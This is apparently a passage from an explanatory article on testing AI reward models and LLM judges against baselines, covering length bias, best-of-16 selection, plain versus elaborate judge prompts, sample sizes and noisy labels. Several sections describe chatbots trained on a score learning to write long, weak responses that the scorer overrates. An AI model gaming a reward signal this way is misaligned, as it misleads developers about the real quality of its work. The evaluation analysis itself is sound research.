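The researchers' own accuracy is an estimated 77%, with an interval of about 68% to 86%, based on 85 of the pairs. To estimate it, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed that proposal with the person whose label they were checking. On the 50 pairs where one such researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. If we treat the pairs as independent, Fable 5's accuracy is between 4 and 30 points lower than the researchers', so it is probably worse, but by an uncertain amount.

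How the researchers worked also affects the comparison. Before any discussion, they agreed on only 53% of pairs, hardly better than chance. The 77% figure comes from researchers who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, and it covers only pairs that one of them found clear.

Baig and colleagues also ran a kind of partial-input check. Each proposal answered a question, but the instructions asked the researchers not to focus on how well it did so. Hiding the question made the models 17 points more accurate on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. That suggests the models had given the question too much weight, but the gain amounts to only about three pairs.

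The main results compare the models with guessing and with researchers, but not with a length baseline. One based on the proposals' word counts would be easy to add, though 92 pairs are too few to reliably detect a small difference in accuracy. If a scorer and a length baseline disagree on 40% of pairs and the scorer is truly five percentage points more accurate, a test needs about 1,250 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

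The small sample also limits what a low score can show. The weakest model scored about 41%, but on 92 pairs a score has to fall below about 40% before guessing becomes an unlikely explanation. The result therefore doesn't show that the model tends to pick the item in each pair that the researchers liked less.

### Testing again after training or selection

Choosing the response with the highest score favours responses that the scorer overrates. Suppose a score is the sum of quality and an unrelated error, both following bell curves with a standard deviation of one point. The best-scoring of 16 responses will score about 2.5 points above average, but its quality will be only 1.25 points above average. The other half of the apparent gain is error. If the errors follow a different pattern, a test on ordinary pairs can't show how large the error in the chosen response will be.

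The baseline should be tested in the same way the scorer is used. If the scorer picks one response from 16, the comparison should include the longest of the 16 or, for maths, the most common answer. If the scorer is used to train a chatbot, a second chatbot should be trained using the baseline instead, with the same prompts and number of steps.

People should then compare the results without knowing which is which, unless the answers are checkable. Another AI judge may share the scorer's bias, as GPT-4 apparently did with Li and colleagues' overlong chatbot. If people truly prefer the scorer's chatbot 55% of the time, an 80% chance of detecting this requires:

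n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784 comparisons

That is a fairly expensive study, but small compared with the cost of training a chatbot on the wrong thing.

### Do elaborate judges beat a plain prompt?

For an elaborate AI judge, the natural baseline is the same language model with a plain prompt. Lail and Markham started from RewardBench 2's standard prompt, which asks for a short explanation and a score from 1 to 10. They then added a sentence suited to the type of question, averaged eight scores, or did both. For maths, the sentence told the judge to focus on valid reasoning and a correct final answer. These are the results for GPT-5.4, with its separate reasoning mode switched off:

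| Judge | Accuracy | Ties | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 71.7% | 20.4% | 1.0 |
| With the added sentence | 74.7% | 17.4% | 1.1 |
| Plain prompt, average of eight scores | 81.5% | 4.5% | 5.0 |
| Added sentence, average of eight | 83.6% | 3.2% | 5.3 |
| The same, with an example already scored | 82.6% | not given | 6.8 |

Much of the apparent gain of almost ten points from averaging comes from counting ties as wrong. If every tie were between the correct response and one other, breaking ties at random would raise accuracy to about 82% for the plain prompt and about 84% for the average of eight, leaving a gain of about two points. The gain would be larger if many ties involved three responses or only wrong ones.

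The fairest baseline for an elaborate judge is therefore a plain prompt with the same number of calls. The added sentence improves on that baseline by 2.1 points, and the scored example gives no improvement.

Someone also has to specify which type of question the judge is facing before the sentence can be used. The sentence didn't help every model. With eight scores, it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on maths from 89.0% to 75.3%. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, reached 84.8% with the plain prompt and eight scores, more than GPT-5.4 did with any of these methods.

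Dev and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, compared a plain prompt containing the rubric with four more elaborate methods on texts that experts had graded. One had a language model rewrite the rubric. Another used DSPy, a program that searches for better prompts. The other two split the rubric into separate judgments, one by checking off a list of required items and the other by dividing broad criteria into weighted parts. The table averages the errors of five language models, as a percentage of the grading scale.

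| Task | Plain prompt | Split rubric | Rewritten rubric | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 12.9 | 15.6 | 13.5 | 25.8 |
| Harmful responses | 11.9 | 25.7 | 45.4 | 20.5 |
| Biology answers | 16.8 | 14.6 | 18.2 | 21.5 |
| Ordering DNA through an online service | 5.8 | 9.2 | 11.7 | 19.0 |

The plain prompt had the lowest error in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and tied for the lowest in another. The clearest exceptions were on the biology answers, where a checklist helped the three smaller models, perhaps because they have trouble keeping track of many requirements at once. With the checklist, Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on those answers fell from 26.3 to 15.5.

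RAND's headline figure, reported by Dev and colleagues, is that the plain prompt reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. That reduction is relative to weaker or older grading models that also used the plain prompt, so it doesn't show how the plain prompt compares with elaborate ones. That evidence is in the table.

Some of the elaborate methods may have failed outright, which would make the plain prompt's advantage look larger than it usually is. On the DNA task, four models had an error of exactly 18.8 with DSPy's prompts. Each model was probably giving nearly every text the same grade, since their errors would be unlikely to match so closely otherwise. A constant baseline would have shown whether this was happening. DSPy and the weighted criteria also learned from examples that language models had written and graded, so better examples might have produced better prompts.

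All five models are older and don't reason at length before answering. The results are a good reason to test a plain prompt first, but they don't show that it will beat every elaborate judge built on a current model.

### What do benchmarks report?

Most benchmarks provide only some of these comparisons. *JudgeBench* (2024) includes a plain prompt that asks only for the preferred response, alongside more elaborate judges such as one that first writes its own answer. TASTE reports chance and human agreement. RM-Bench's split by style is a form of stratified accuracy, and AlpacaEval adjusts its win rates for length.

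In other cases, later researchers added the baseline, as Nandakishore did for RewardBench and Perrella and colleagues did for a translation competition. Chen and colleagues' benchmark of long texts still has no length baseline in its main comparison.

Benchmark developers could add most of this with very little extra work, because they already have the texts and labels. A results table needs rows for a baseline that always gives the same answer, a baseline that prefers either longer or shorter responses, depending on which worked on separate data, and a named model given a plain prompt. If developers also published each scorer's verdict on every pair, anyone else could run the paired and stratified tests.

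### Is a better average sometimes enough?

These tests may be stricter than necessary when new cases resemble the test cases and nobody changes their behaviour in response to the scores. Under those conditions, a charity that wants to decide which applications its staff read first doesn't need a scorer that is right for the right reasons, and 70% is better than 60%.

The average is less reassuring when the mix of cases changes. If length is right on only 30% of new pairs, the scorer in the example will get:

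0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%

A scorer that gets 70% in both groups would still get 70% if the mix of the two groups changed. Training a chatbot on the score can change the mix, because the chatbot learns to write the long, weak responses that the scorer overrates. Applicants who learn how the scorer works can do the same.

An average can also hide which applicants the errors affect. When the shorter of two applications is the better one, this scorer ranks it lower 60% of the time. A charity might accept that error rate in a first sort that people check later, but not in a final decision.

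### What if noisy labels hide the difference?

A good scorer can tie with a weak baseline because the labels are poor. If each label has a chance e of being wrong, and the mistakes are random, then:

measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

Random label errors shrink a scorer's measured lead over a baseline but don't remove it. Suppose the scorer is actually right 90% of the time and the baseline 65%. If 16% of the labels are wrong, their measured accuracies will be about 77% and 60%. If 30% are wrong, they will be 66% and 56%, a lead of 10 points instead of 25. More data can make up for these errors, but detecting the same true difference takes roughly 6 times as many pairs when 30% of the labels are wrong as when none are.

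More data won't help if the annotators take the same shortcut as the baseline. Suppose the longer response is truly better in half of all pairs. If annotators judge half the pairs properly and choose the longer response in the rest, a perfect judge and a length baseline will both score 75% against their labels. The annotators may also agree with one another often, because they share the habit.

The remedy is a different kind of label, such as a checkable answer or a judgment people reach after discussing the case. Researchers can also plant a known signal in the data to test whether their method detects it. Eldagla and colleagues did this after finding no benefit from adapting to individual users. When they gave two groups of users opposite artificial preferences, held-out accuracy rose from about 54% to 83%. Their method could therefore detect individual preferences of that strength and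 form, but it might miss weaker ones.

A scorer that ties with the baseline on noisy labels may still be better, but the tie gives a developer no evidence that the scorer is worth its extra cost.
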